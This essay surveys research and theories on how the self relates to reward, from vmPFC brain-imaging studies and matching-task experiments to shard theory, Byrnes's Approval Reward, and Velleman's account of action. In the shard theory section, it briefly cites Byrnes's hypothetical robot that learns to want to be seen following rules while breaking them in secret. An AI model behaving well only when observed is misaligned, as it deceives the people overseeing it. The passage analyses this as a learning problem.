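Dozens of studies have found activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people judge their own traits, and others have found it when they remember their lives or think about their goals. The region also responds to the value of food and money. In *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing*, D'Argembeau (2013) connects these findings with the valuation hypothesis, which is that the region registers how much self-related things matter to the person.

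The most direct evidence comes from a study in which participants had their brains scanned while judging whether traits such as "honest" and "punctual" described them. Afterwards, they rated how sure they were of each answer and how important it was to them to have or not have the trait. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with importance, while activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, just above it, rose with certainty.

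D'Argembeau also reports that the ventromedial region was more active when people judged their present traits than their traits five years in the past or future. In a related study, people whose activity dropped more for their future selves were more inclined to take a small sum now over a larger one later. In another study, people imagined that they owned some objects and that someone called Alex owned others. The region responded more to objects they liked, but only if the objects were their own, and the more it responded, the less willing they were to trade them. The man who would not sell his grandfather's watch might show a strong response like this.

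However, something can matter to a person without being rewarding. Suppose a woman values being honest at 8, being punctual at 1 and being a coward at −8. A brain region that tracked reward would respond most to the thought of being honest and least to the thought of being a coward, while one that tracked importance would respond strongly to both and only weakly to punctuality. The trait study asked how important it was to have *or not have* each trait, so its ratings measured importance and could not distinguish importance from reward.

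Research on depression suggests that what matters to people can differ from what rewards them. In one study described by D'Argembeau, patients' ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when they considered their negative traits than their positive ones, and cognitive behavioural therapy reversed this pattern. If the activity represented reward, the patients must have found their faults more rewarding than their strengths before therapy. A supporter of self-verification might accept something like that, but the simpler explanation is that their faults mattered more to them. The valuation hypothesis therefore supports reward maximisation less than its name suggests, although the results of the experiment with owned objects do look like ordinary valuation.

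### What shared activity leaves open

Enzi and colleagues' brain scans cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both money and the self. Each measurement covered a block of tissue about 3.5 by 3.5 by 4 millimetres, which contains a huge number of neurons. Some of those neurons could respond to money and others to the self.

The brain regions involved in judging oneself and in valuing things may also overlap less than their names imply. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* took one medial prefrontal region from a meta-analysis of 25 studies of how people judge their own personality, and another from a meta-analysis of 206 studies of value. The regions measured 2.54 and 3.58 cubic centimetres but shared only 0.016 cubic centimetres, less than 1 per cent of either. Both regions covered only the places where activity was most consistent across studies, so weaker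 activity around them may overlap more.

Researchers also cannot safely infer a mental process from activity in a brain region that many processes use. In *What Is Self Specific*, Legrand and Ruby found that the network people use to judge how things relate to themselves, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex, is also active when they infer what others are thinking, remember, reason and rest. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve reward and 50 per cent of tasks that don't. If half of the tasks involve reward, finding activity there raises the probability that a given task does from 50 per cent to only 62 per cent.

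Decoding would provide stronger evidence. With this method, researchers could train a computer program to tell large sums of money from small ones using the detailed pattern of activity in a brain region, not just its overall level. They could then test whether the same program can tell the traits a person is proud of from those she is ashamed of. If it can, the brain probably represents the two kinds of value in a similar way.

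A brain region's overall activity is a poor guide to whether value can be decoded from it. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, activity in the ventromedial region rose with the value of the option people chose relative to the one they rejected. Yet a decoder could recover this value from the dorsomedial region and not from the ventromedial one.

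Brain injuries can show whether a mental process depends on a particular brain region. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex disturbs how people value things. D'Argembeau cites a patient with extensive damage there who still had a largely intact self-concept and could introspect. People don't seem to need the region to know what they are like, though they may need it to care about what they are like. Researchers could give such patients the same choice Swann gave his participants, between an admirer and a critic. If patients who had become less sensitive to money had also stopped preferring feedback that fits their self-view, that would be good evidence for a shared process. However, one injury can damage two neighbouring systems, so researchers would need to find the same pattern in several patients.

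Researchers could use drugs that act on dopamine to test whether learning about oneself relies on the same reward prediction errors as learning about money. If it does, a drug that makes people adjust their bets faster after a win should also make them revise their opinion of themselves faster after unexpected praise.

### Matching shapes to "me" and to money

Psychologists have also compared self and reward without a scanner, using a matching task. Participants first learn pairs such as a circle for "me" and a diamond for "stranger". A shape and a label then appear together for a fraction of a second, and participants press a key to say whether the pair is correct. They respond faster to the shape that stands for themselves, even though they learned its meaning only minutes earlier. They also respond faster to a shape that stands for a larger sum of money.

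*The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects* (Yankouskaya, Lovett and Sui, 2022) gave 60 young adults three versions of this task. In the money version, correct matches earned 8 pence for the "£8" shape and 2 pence for the "£2" shape.

| Labels | Median advantage for the first label | People who showed the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Me / Stranger | 58 milliseconds | 50 of 60 |
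| £8 / £2 | 21 milliseconds | 38 of 60 |
| Happy / Neutral | 57 milliseconds | 54 of 60 |

People with a large advantage for "me" did not tend to have a large one for money, as they should have if a general sensitivity to reward produced both. The correlation was −.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.34 to .15. The advantages for money and happiness were correlated at .47, but the advantage for "me" was not clearly related to either. Yankouskaya and colleagues conclude that the advantage for "me" has an independent origin.

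Measurement error might hide a relationship. People's speeds for each label were fairly reliable (from .70 to .85), but each advantage is the difference between two speeds, which is usually less reliable because it combines the errors in both measurements and removes much of what they have in common. The correlation between money and happiness suggests that the money advantage was reliable enough to detect a relationship, but no similar result suggests this for the "me" advantage.

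Even a true correlation of zero would not show that the brain uses separate systems. Some people love chocolate and are indifferent to cheese, but that does not mean they value the two foods with different systems. The result counts against a general appetite for reward that includes the self, but people could still value themselves and money on a common scale.

The timing of the advantages is better evidence that the effects of self and reward differ. People responded faster to "me" than to "stranger" across both quick and slow responses. The larger sum had a clear advantage only in the slower participants' later responses. But "me" is also a shorter and more familiar word than "stranger", so people may have recognised it faster regardless of its value.

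Wang, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *A Combined Effect of Self and Reward*, put the two influences into the same shapes. In one condition, a triangle might mean "yourself and $200" and a square "a stranger and $50". In another, the larger sum went with the stranger. If *S* is the advantage of the self and *M* the advantage of the larger sum, and the two simply add up, then

advantage when self and money agree = *S* + *M*

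advantage when self and money conflict = *S* − *M*

Among 33 students, "yourself and $50" still had an advantage over "a stranger and $200", and it was not significantly smaller than the advantage when the self was paired with the larger sum. *M* was therefore small compared with *S*. Another 32 students did the task with a friend in place of the stranger. For them, "yourself and $50" had no advantage over "a friend and $200", so *S* and *M* were about equal.

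As expected, *S* was smaller when the other person was a friend. But money also seemed to matter more in that experiment, although the sums were the same, which simple addition does not predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that people become more sensitive to reward when they compare themselves with a friend. The difference might also be due to chance, since two separate groups took part. "$200" was only a label and participants received a fixed payment, so the experiment compared the idea of oneself with the idea of money, not with an actual reward.

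Real money seems to affect how the brain responds to the self. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Promotes Self-Face Processing*, showed 18 students either a 100-yuan note or blank paper, followed by a photograph of their own face, a friend's or a stranger's. After seeing the note, students earned money if they correctly judged which way the face was turned. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the face appeared, the note increased the brain's electrical response by 1.1 microvolts for the student's own face, 0.6 for a friend's and 0.2 for a stranger's. Earlier electrical responses showed no such clear pattern. The larger increase for the student's own face is difficult to reconcile with complete segregation, but fits both of the other models. The money may also have made students more attentive, which might have helped most with a face they already found interesting. It did not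 speed up their responses to their own faces more than to other people's.

### What identity adds to a choice

Even if the brain processes self and reward separately at first, it has to bring them together when a person chooses between them. *Finding the 'Self' in Self-Regulation* (Berkman, Livingston and Kahn, 2017) describes how this might happen with an identity-value model, in which an option becomes more valuable to a person if it is relevant to her identity. That identity includes her core values, the groups she belongs to and her long-term goals.

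O'Leary, Uusberg and Gross (2017), in *Identity and Self-Control*, explain the model with a hungry man who is choosing between potato chips and carrots. Each snack has a score for taste and a score for health. The man's brain multiplies each score by how much he cares about that attribute, then adds up the results. If he thinks of himself as a healthy person and something reminds him of this, identity becomes a third attribute. With some invented numbers, the sums might be:

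| Snack | Taste (weight 0.7) | Health (weight 0.3) | Identity (weight 0.4) | Total without identity | Total with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Carrots | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

He chooses the chips if he isn't thinking about his identity and probably the carrots if he is. The carrots are only probable because, in the model, the brain builds up the value of each option gradually and with some random variation, until one reaches a threshold. The model explains the choice without a separate faculty of willpower.

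In *The identity-value model of self-regulation* (2017), a reply to commentators, Berkman and colleagues argue partly from the overlap between identity and value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. For the reasons already given, this overlap is weak support. The original paper also makes the more demanding prediction that if making a behaviour more relevant to someone's identity improves their self-control, changes in subjective value and in the brain systems behind it should account for the improvement.

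Tests related to the model have mainly concerned the broader idea that self-control is a weighted sum. An earlier study, *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009), encouraged this idea. Dieters made real food choices in a scanner, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in those who showed self-control, but only taste in the others. Long-term concerns can therefore contribute to the brain's value signal. But a dieter can care about her health without thinking of herself as a healthy person, so the study does not show that identity contributes too. In *The Development of Self and Identity in Adolescence*, Pfeifer and Berkman (2018) extend the model to teenagers, whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is especially active in tasks about the self, but they do not test it.

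### Adding value or changing the weights

O'Leary and colleagues describe another way identity can affect a choice. People's goals form a hierarchy, in which being a good person might include being healthy, and being healthy includes eating well. A higher goal can strengthen or weaken the goals below it. Suppose thinking of himself as a healthy person raises the weight the man gives to health from 0.3 to 0.5 and has no other effect. The chips then score 6.1 and the carrots 6.6, so he again chooses the carrots.

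The two accounts predict the same choice of snack but disagree about whether identity is a reward. In the identity-value model, acting like a healthy person has value of its own. In the other account, identity only changes the weights, so it helps determine what the man finds rewarding but adds no reward itself. An experimenter could test this by offering him something that expresses the identity but does nothing for his health, such as a badge from a healthy-eating club. He should be willing to pay for the badge if identity adds value, but not if it only makes him care more about health.

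In either case, the reward function has to include his idea of himself. The carrots score 5 for identity only because he counts eating them as something a healthy person does. Brosch and Sander (2013) observe that brain research on value has paid less attention to why people value what they value, and a map of brain activity cannot explain this.

A brain could plausibly add up a few weighted attributes, and the study of dieters suggests that it does something similar. It is less obvious how it would work out the identity score, because it must first recognise which actions fit the person's self-image. *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making* says it is still unclear how the brain computes even the general value signal.

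The identity-value model does make one prediction that distinguishes it from a rival theory. Some psychologists think self-control improves when people think abstractly or about the future. In their reply, Berkman and colleagues predict that a concrete thought relevant to identity will help more than an abstract thought unrelated to it. For example, the man should be more likely to choose carrots after picturing the soup his family always makes with them than after considering why health matters in general.

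Its predictions will be less useful if identity changes from one setting to another. Oyserman (2017) argues in *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation* that the stability of identity is a useful illusion. If she is right, the weight a researcher measures in the laboratory may be of little use in predicting what the man will eat at home.

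## Building a self-image out of an innate reward for approval

The identity-value model gives carrots extra value because the man thinks healthy people eat them, but it doesn't explain how being a healthy person came to matter to him. Genes give babies a liking for sugar and smiling faces. They are much less likely to give anyone a liking for being healthy or honest, because nobody is born with those ideas. A child develops the concept "I am an honest person" over many years, and no circuit laid down before birth could recognise it.

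In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed that people build their self-images out of a single innate reward for being liked by people they like. If he is right, a reward function can explain much about identity without containing any idea of who the person is.

### What genes cannot find in a brain

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner considers whether genes could make people afraid of death by building a circuit that detects thoughts of it. Genes can attach a circuit to the retina because its cells end up in predictable places. Such a circuit could trigger reward at the sight of a cute face. But children have to learn the concept of death, and one child's brain may store it differently from another's. An engineer who wants a machine to value trees has the same problem. Before the machine has learned anything, the engineer can't write a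 program that will find its concept of a tree.

Turner concludes that genes cannot directly reward or punish thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status. Genes might be able to locate the concept of a person if it always formed in the same position relative to, say, the areas that process shapes. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, yet blind people care about others too. He put the chance that genes have access to several thoughts of this kind at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

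This is a strong argument against a fixed connection between genes and a concept, but there may be an indirect connection. A critic of the essay pointed out that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from older parts that regulate the body. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the old fear response, although no gene specifies the idea of a weapon. The reply accepted that the essay should have discussed this point, but asked for evidence that genes could be connected to abstract ideas this way.

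Turner could still be right even though twin studies suggest that people's values are partly heritable. Genes could influence values without locating any concepts, for example by making some people more fearful or more sensitive to smiles.

### Values that form around a reward

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner also published in 2022, describes how people could come to value things that their genes cannot specify. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, and it forms in the same way as the fondness for friends and pizza in Turner's example. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The reward from the smile strengthens thoughts such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and with repetition these thoughts become a lasting influence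 in favour of friendship.

Honesty could begin in the same way. A girl admits that she broke a vase, and her mother smiles at her for owning up. The reward strengthens the thought of telling the truth, and perhaps also the thought "I am honest", if she had it. Her genes only had to make the smile rewarding. Turner argues that trained learners need not want the reward that trained them, so she may come to want honesty itself.

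One criticism is that shards are too closely tied to particular situations. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that it resembles conditioning but does not address top-down influences on what people learn to value. A self-image seems to be one such influence. A woman who decides she is honest may become more truthful in her tax returns, compliments and job applications all at once, without a separate reward for each.

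Shard theory also has trouble explaining honesty that nobody notices. Suppose telling the truth is worth 4 to the girl when her mother is watching, and she at first expects the same in private. If private honesty brings her nothing, her estimate of its value falls to 1.4 after ten occasions and 0.5 after twenty, with a learning rate of 0.1. She ends up wanting her mother to *see* her being honest. Byrnes makes this point about a robot whose owner secretly rewards it for following rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, which is compatible with breaking them in secret.

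Turner could reply that a girl who already values honesty will try to protect that value, much as people who love their dogs decline to wirehead. But she would have to foresee the threat, and small temptations to lie come up too often for her to avoid them all. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues more generally that people soon lose a desire that stops predicting reward. She will therefore stay honest in private only if she gets some reward for it while she is alone.

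### From real approval to imagined approval

Byrnes thinks a circuit deep in the brain rewards people according to how others feel. *Social drives 1* divides these rewards into four types, depending on whether someone sees the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
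|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy | Approval Reward: it feels good when they like me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

"Friend" here includes anyone the person likes or admires. The reward is also larger when the other person seems important, so praise from a hero is more rewarding than praise from a passer-by. Disapproval from friends and heroes produces a negative reward.

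Sympathy and approval can both motivate a kind act. Sympathy Reward makes the hospice volunteer want her patients to suffer less, but when they do, it should only bring her mood back to normal. Byrnes observes that people often feel *better* than normal after relieving someone's suffering, and attributes the difference to Approval Reward.

People also get a fainter version of the same reward from merely imagining approval. Byrnes explains this with the example of a spider. Genes can build a circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that responds to the belief that there is a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict when the innate circuit will respond, and that this prediction can itself set off the response. Believing there is a spider behind the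 sofa therefore feels bad too, because a hidden spider has a lot in common with a visible one. In the same way, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, even though nobody is smiling at her.

This gives the girl a reason to stay honest in private. If imagining her mother's approval is worth 1, her estimate of the value of private honesty will fall from 4 towards 1, but no lower. She will still be tempted by a lie worth 3, but not by one worth 0.5. Byrnes accepts that imagined approval may have only a small influence when someone is sure that nobody will find out.

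However, it is unclear why imagined approval keeps its force. If the brain corrected its prediction each time no smile followed, the reward would wear off. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, the reward would lose nearly two-thirds of its strength after a hundred imaginings. Byrnes thinks that innate circuits sometimes accept a prediction when they have no evidence of their own, in which case the brain would have nothing to correct. He may be right, but therapists can weaken some fears by having patients repeatedly imagine what they fear. Imagined approval may last because real approval keeps renewing it. If so, a person's private standards would weaken over years of isolation.

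### From imagined approval to desires of one's own

Since imagining approval is easy and immediately rewarding, Byrnes expects people to do it constantly. He would not be surprised if an ordinary person did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, though this figure is a guess. When someone he admires compliments one of his own essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he now thinks that as he rereads, he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

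The habit affects how people think about themselves. Thinking of oneself as a person with an injured knee, unlike just feeling the pain, includes some idea of how one looks from outside. Byrnes argues that thoughts about oneself therefore tend to feel good or bad depending on how one would look to people one admires. He allows that they can also feel good or bad for reasons unrelated to other people.

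Finally, people treat a desire as their own if it feels good in thoughts of this kind. Byrnes imagines someone who likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors, he will see walking as what he really wants and reading as a weakness that keeps him indoors. If they admire well-read people, he will blame his restlessness for taking him away from his books. He may like each activity just as much in both cases, but his friends' admiration affects which one he makes an effort to do and which desire he would strengthen if he could.

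This could explain why the woman in the earlier example would take the music course and refuse the pill. She can easily imagine people she admires being impressed if she learned to love classical music, but not if she learned to love counting blades of grass. Her reward function wouldn't have to contain an ideal of herself or a standard for distinguishing learning from interference. The explanation also predicts that she would find the pill more tempting if everyone she admired had taken it, as in Paul's story about vampires.

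### The addict who wishes he had no craving

In a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on.

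Byrnes's account can describe all three addicts. The thought of the drug might be worth 8 to each of them. The thought of himself as someone who takes it might be worth −6 to the unwilling addict, who imagines how his sister would see him, 3 to the willing addict, whose heroes were musicians who took the same drug, and 0 to the wanton. When the unwilling addict has both thoughts in mind, the total is 2, so he takes the drug but wishes he didn't want it.

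But the unwilling addict may not need anyone's approval to dislike his craving. He wants to be healthy and keep his job, and the craving leads him to a drug that threatens both. Ordinary planning is then enough to make him want to lose the craving. A clinic could distinguish the two explanations by offering him a safe, free and legal supply that didn't interfere with his work. If he still wished he had no craving, planning for his health and job would not explain why. If he stopped wishing it, imagined disapproval was probably not the main reason.

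Philosophers have also asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that they are just more desires, and Pettigrew raises a similar worry about people who wish they preferred Handel to reality television. Byrnes's account doesn't give them special authority either. It suggests that people feel such desires are more truly their own because of what their friends would think. An addict who accepted this explanation might reasonably wonder whether to side with his sister or the musicians.

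### A looking glass and a gauge

Charles Cooley described something similar in 1902. According to his idea of the looking-glass self, people imagine how they appear to someone else, imagine that person's judgement, and feel pride or shame as a result. Byrnes adds a proposal about where the feeling comes from and a claim that it determines which desires people adopt.

According to the psychologist Mark Leary's sociometer theory, self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people value and accept someone. In a 1995 experiment, Leary and his colleagues told participants that they would work either in a group or alone. Some participants thought the other members had decided this, while others thought it was random. Being left out made people feel worse about themselves when they thought the group had chosen it, but not when they thought it was chance. They were responding to what exclusion implied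 about other people's opinions of them, not just to the prospect of working alone.

Leary compares self-esteem to a car's fuel gauge, which matters to a driver only because she needs fuel. On this view, people who seem to be pursuing self-esteem are really pursuing acceptance. Byrnes's account implies that people can raise their self-esteem by imagining approval, and that they do so all day long. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about someone who can easily picture admirers but has no real ones. Her self-esteem should be low if it accurately tracks acceptance, but could be fairly high if imagined approval is enough.

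Geert-Jan Will and colleagues tested a mathematical version of the gauge in "Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem" (2017). Participants in a brain scanner learned whether strangers who had supposedly read their personal profiles approved of them. The strangers belonged to groups that differed in how often they approved, so participants could learn what to expect from each. Every so often, they rated how good they felt about themselves. In simplified form, the model is

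self-esteem now = usual level + weight × recent prediction errors about approval

where older errors count for less. Score approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. Someone who expects a friendly group to approve of her 85 per cent of the time gains only 0.15 from its approval and loses 0.85 from its disapproval. With a group that approves 15 per cent of the time, she gains 0.85 and loses 0.15. The same approval therefore does nearly six times as much for her self-esteem when it comes from the harsher group.

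Prediction errors like these explained much of the rise and fall in people's self-esteem. The errors correlated with activity in an area that included the ventral striatum, and the resulting changes in self-esteem correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These findings support the idea that people learn about their own worth much as they learn about other rewards, although the findings have the usual limits of studies that look for overlapping brain activity.

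A second study by Will and colleagues, published in 2020, compared 61 people whose self-esteem was in the top or bottom tenth of a sample of 2,402. They were asked to predict whether others would like them. People with low self-esteem kept expecting dislike and revised this expectation less after feedback, yet their momentary feelings about themselves changed more. This resembles what Swann found, in that praise can lift such people's feelings without changing what they believe about themselves.

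These results give Byrnes's account only limited support. A similar formula describes how happy people feel while gambling, so the self-esteem ratings may partly have measured mood. The studies also examined how good people felt about themselves, whereas Byrnes wants to explain which traits and desires people adopt, such as a desire to be honest. If only surprising approval raises self-esteem, approval that someone imagines thousands of times a day should soon stop making them feel better, even if it continues to guide what they do.

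Swann's findings are also a direct problem for Byrnes's account, because a person who wants approval should not choose a critic over an admirer. She might avoid the admirer because she pictures his disappointment when he gets to know her, but the reasons Swann's participants gave sound more like a desire for accuracy or fit than a fear of disappointing anyone.

### Whether approval could have started the norms

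A reader of Byrnes's proposal objected that Approval Reward can keep a norm going but cannot easily start one. If Carol's friends admire honesty, being honest will make them like her. But punishing a liar will impress them only if they already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone for lying, nobody would have a reason to expect approval for doing so. Sympathy for the victims could have started the punishment of harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain why people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

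Byrnes answers in two steps. First, people get angry with each other for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Because Beth is making the evening worse for her, Alice starts to treat her as an enemy. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at whatever they dislike. Second, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol can get angry with Ella to show Doris that she values honesty too, and she finds the prospect of Doris's approval rewarding.

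The objector found this plausible but asked how the brain decides who is a friend and who is an enemy. People often stop admiring someone because they discover that he lied, which suggests they already had a standard of honesty when they chose whom to admire. If so, the standard can't simply come from the people they admire now, though it could come from people they admired earlier, such as their parents.

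*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this process started the transmission of norms. But it defines a norm only as a regularity in behaviour. Approval can easily make a group's behaviour more regular, but the objection was about why people punish those who depart from the norm.

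Many researchers think people have a psychological system specifically for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes one that learns the rules around a person, keeps her behaviour in line with them, and motivates her to punish people who break them. This explains punishment without appealing to approval. However, if the system is innate, it faces Turner's problem, because it has to recognise something as abstract as a rule in a brain that has not learned any yet.

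In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes challenges the idea that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and argues for an explanation based on cultural evolution. This explanation is easier to reconcile with Turner's argument, and it is compatible with an innate liking for approval as long as that liking is not specific to norms.

### Standards that nobody else shares

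Byrnes argues that when people keep to standards that everyone around them rejects, the audience they admire is somewhere else. A teenager who ignores 40-year-olds may be copying 17-year-olds, and someone who defies all her friends may be thinking of a historical figure, a film character or the general idea that authenticity is admirable. He thinks that really lonely dissent is rare and feels far more embarrassing than ordinary rebellion.

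Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much approval matters to them. In experiments published by Leary and colleagues in 2003, people who said their self-esteem was unaffected by others' opinions reacted to approval and rejection about as strongly as people who said it was affected. So a dissenter's belief that she doesn't care what anyone thinks is not good evidence against Byrnes.

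But his reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because for any standard, someone can think of a dead philosopher or an imaginary character who would have approved of it. The theory can be tested only if researchers find out whom a person admires before looking at what she values. They could ask new students to list the people whose opinion matters most to them, find out what those people value, and check whether the students' ideals move towards those values over the next year. Friends tend to choose each other for their shared values, so the most useful cases would be students with randomly assigned roommates.

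It is also unclear whether private standards need an audience to last. Wolff attributes good behaviour in private to habits that once protected people's reputations. Byrnes adds an immediate reward for behaving well. Both accounts can explain why a man keeps his dead father's rule of never borrowing money. If he found letters showing that his father had borrowed freely and seen nothing wrong with it, Byrnes's theory predicts that he would immediately feel less bound by the rule. A habit should weaken more slowly, and a standard he had made his own might not weaken at all.

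### People who care little for approval

If people build a self-image out of Approval Reward, those who feel little of it should have a weaker sense of who they are. In May 2026 Byrnes added that at least some sociopaths do seem to lack a strong, stable sense of self, and he suggested that weak Approval Reward is the reason. He thinks sociopathy comes from unusually low physiological arousal, meaning that sociopaths' bodies react weakly to events. In his theory, arousal multiplies the rewards people get from each other but not most other rewards, such as eating when hungry. A sociopath would therefore enjoy food as much as anyone but get little from being liked. Like Frankfurt's wanton, he might have plenty of desires but no particular view about which of them he ought to have.

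This is a good kind of prediction because it connects two traits that other theories give no obvious reason to connect. So far, though, it rests on an impression of how some sociopaths describe themselves, which Byrnes already knew about when he offered the explanation. Clinicians also count grandiose self-worth as a sign of psychopathy, a closely related condition. Someone can have a high opinion of himself without a clear idea of what he is like, so researchers would have to measure the two separately. Low arousal might also weaken the sense of self directly, by dulling the bodily feelings that help people know what they want.

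The prediction is harder to apply to people without the disorder. Will and colleagues found that approval had *more* effect on people with low self-esteem, who also tend to have a less clear self-concept. Perhaps someone who gets too little reward from approval never forms a settled self-image, while someone who gets too much has one that changes with every compliment. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with more results unless someone specifies in advance how much is too much.

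### An innate reward and a learned self

Approval Reward comes closer than any earlier reconstruction to explaining identity with a simple reward signal. In a baby, the reward could depend on a few things that an innate circuit can detect, such as a smile, eye contact and a rise in arousal, so the baby needs no beliefs about what kind of person she is. In an adult, the reward is no longer simple, because it also depends on predictions that use everything she has learned, including her ideas of honesty and of herself. But the theory can explain how those ideas came to affect the reward, whereas in the other accounts they had to be part of it from the start.

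The reward does not determine the content of anyone's identity. It would make one person proud of being honest and another proud of being ruthless, depending on whom they admire. To explain why a woman values honesty, we have to know the history of her family and friends, and why they value it. Approval might explain how she acquired the value, but other causes must explain why honesty spread so much more widely than an admiration for baggy jeans.

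The theory requires only learned predictions and a few innate responses, so a brain could probably implement it, but nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes thinks it lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he expects separate groups of neurons for "friend" and "enemy" to inhibit each other, much as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. He says that these groups are hypothetical, and that what he describes as one circuit could be two, three or seven.

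Approval Reward also explains self-image much better than it explains self-understanding. Byrnes expects people's ideas of themselves to be badly skewed towards whatever their friends admire, so a person who followed this reward alone would often be wrong about why she acts as she does. Someone who rereads old diaries to find out why her marriage failed may discover things that would impress nobody. She could be motivated by the imagined approval of people who value honest self-examination, but she might also find it hard to live with not understanding part of her life.

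## The proposal that people act in order to make sense of themselves

The accounts of identity so far try to explain self-understanding in terms of reward. The philosopher David Velleman instead starts with a standing desire to know what one is doing and why. He thinks people have this desire and that it shapes how they pursue everything else, including food, comfort and approval.

Ruth walks into her kitchen after dinner and stops because she has forgotten what she came for. Nothing prevents her from having a glass of water or going to sit down, and she would quite like to do either. But she stands there until she remembers the dirty plates, and then she starts washing up. On Velleman's theory, she stopped because she had lost track of what she was doing, and started again because she could once more make sense of it.

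### From bad spelling to a theory of action

Velleman first argued for this desire on philosophical grounds. He later looked for support in psychology, starting with Prescott Lecky's *Self-Consistency*, published posthumously in 1945. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, Velleman (2009) quotes Lecky's claim that all psychological phenomena illustrate "the single principle of unity or self-consistency". Lecky's example was an intelligent student who cannot learn to spell, despite long periods of extra teaching. The student had accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller and made it part of his definition of himself. In Lecky's view, he misspells words for the same reason that he doesn't steal, because spelling well and stealing would both conflict with that definition.

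In *Self to Self*, a collection that reprints the essay, Velleman (2020) grants that Lecky exaggerated, since many things can make someone spell badly. But he agrees that people have such a motive, and his own theory of action depends on it.

People want to understand the world, including their own behaviour. Ruth can satisfy this desire by doing something and working out afterwards why she did it, or by doing only what she can already explain. The second way lets her thoughts about the immediate future influence what she does. If she thinks "I'm going to wash up" and does so, she knows what she is doing, but if she drifts over to the window instead, she doesn't. Her desire to know what she is doing therefore gives her a motive to do whatever she has just thought she would do. Velleman says that such a thought is an intention.

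The thought has to fit what Ruth believes about her motives, habits and circumstances, such as that the plates are dirty and that she hates finding them in the morning. She could make no sense of ironing them, for example. Velleman argues that these motives, habits and circumstances are what we ordinarily call her reasons. For him, a reason is a consideration in light of which an action makes sense to the person doing it.

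The desire to make sense also separates actions from mere behaviour. If Ruth hums while she washes up and doesn't notice, the humming is something that happens to her. Washing up is an action because she guides it by her idea of what she is doing.

According to Velleman (2002), in *Motivation by Ideal*, the desire to make sense of oneself stays in the background and influences which other motive a person acts on, so Ruth does not wash up in order to understand herself. Suppose her wish to sit down has a strength of 5 and her wish for a clean kitchen has a strength of 4. She has washed up every night for years, so sitting down now would puzzle her. If that prospect reduces her motivation to sit down by 2, to 3, she washes up.

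In these calculations, making sense is a condition on what she does rather than a reward she pursues. She won't go on washing plates all night merely because washing plates makes sense. *Special Issue VII* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), a journal symposium on Velleman's work, reports that he compares this to efficiency, which people can pursue only in the course of pursuing other aims.

### A boring task and a dollar

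Velleman says he has philosophical reasons for wanting the theory to be true, but that these are not evidence for it. He turns to social psychology for evidence, especially to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people supposedly feel when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes.

In the classic experiment, published by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie.

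On Velleman's reading, the students lied mainly because of the experimenter's authority, a kind of pressure that people greatly underestimate. The students paid $20 thought the money explained what they had said. The students paid $1 had no such explanation, so they supplied one by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks. Similarly, if Ruth found herself telling a neighbour, for no good reason, that washing up relaxes her, she might conclude that it does.

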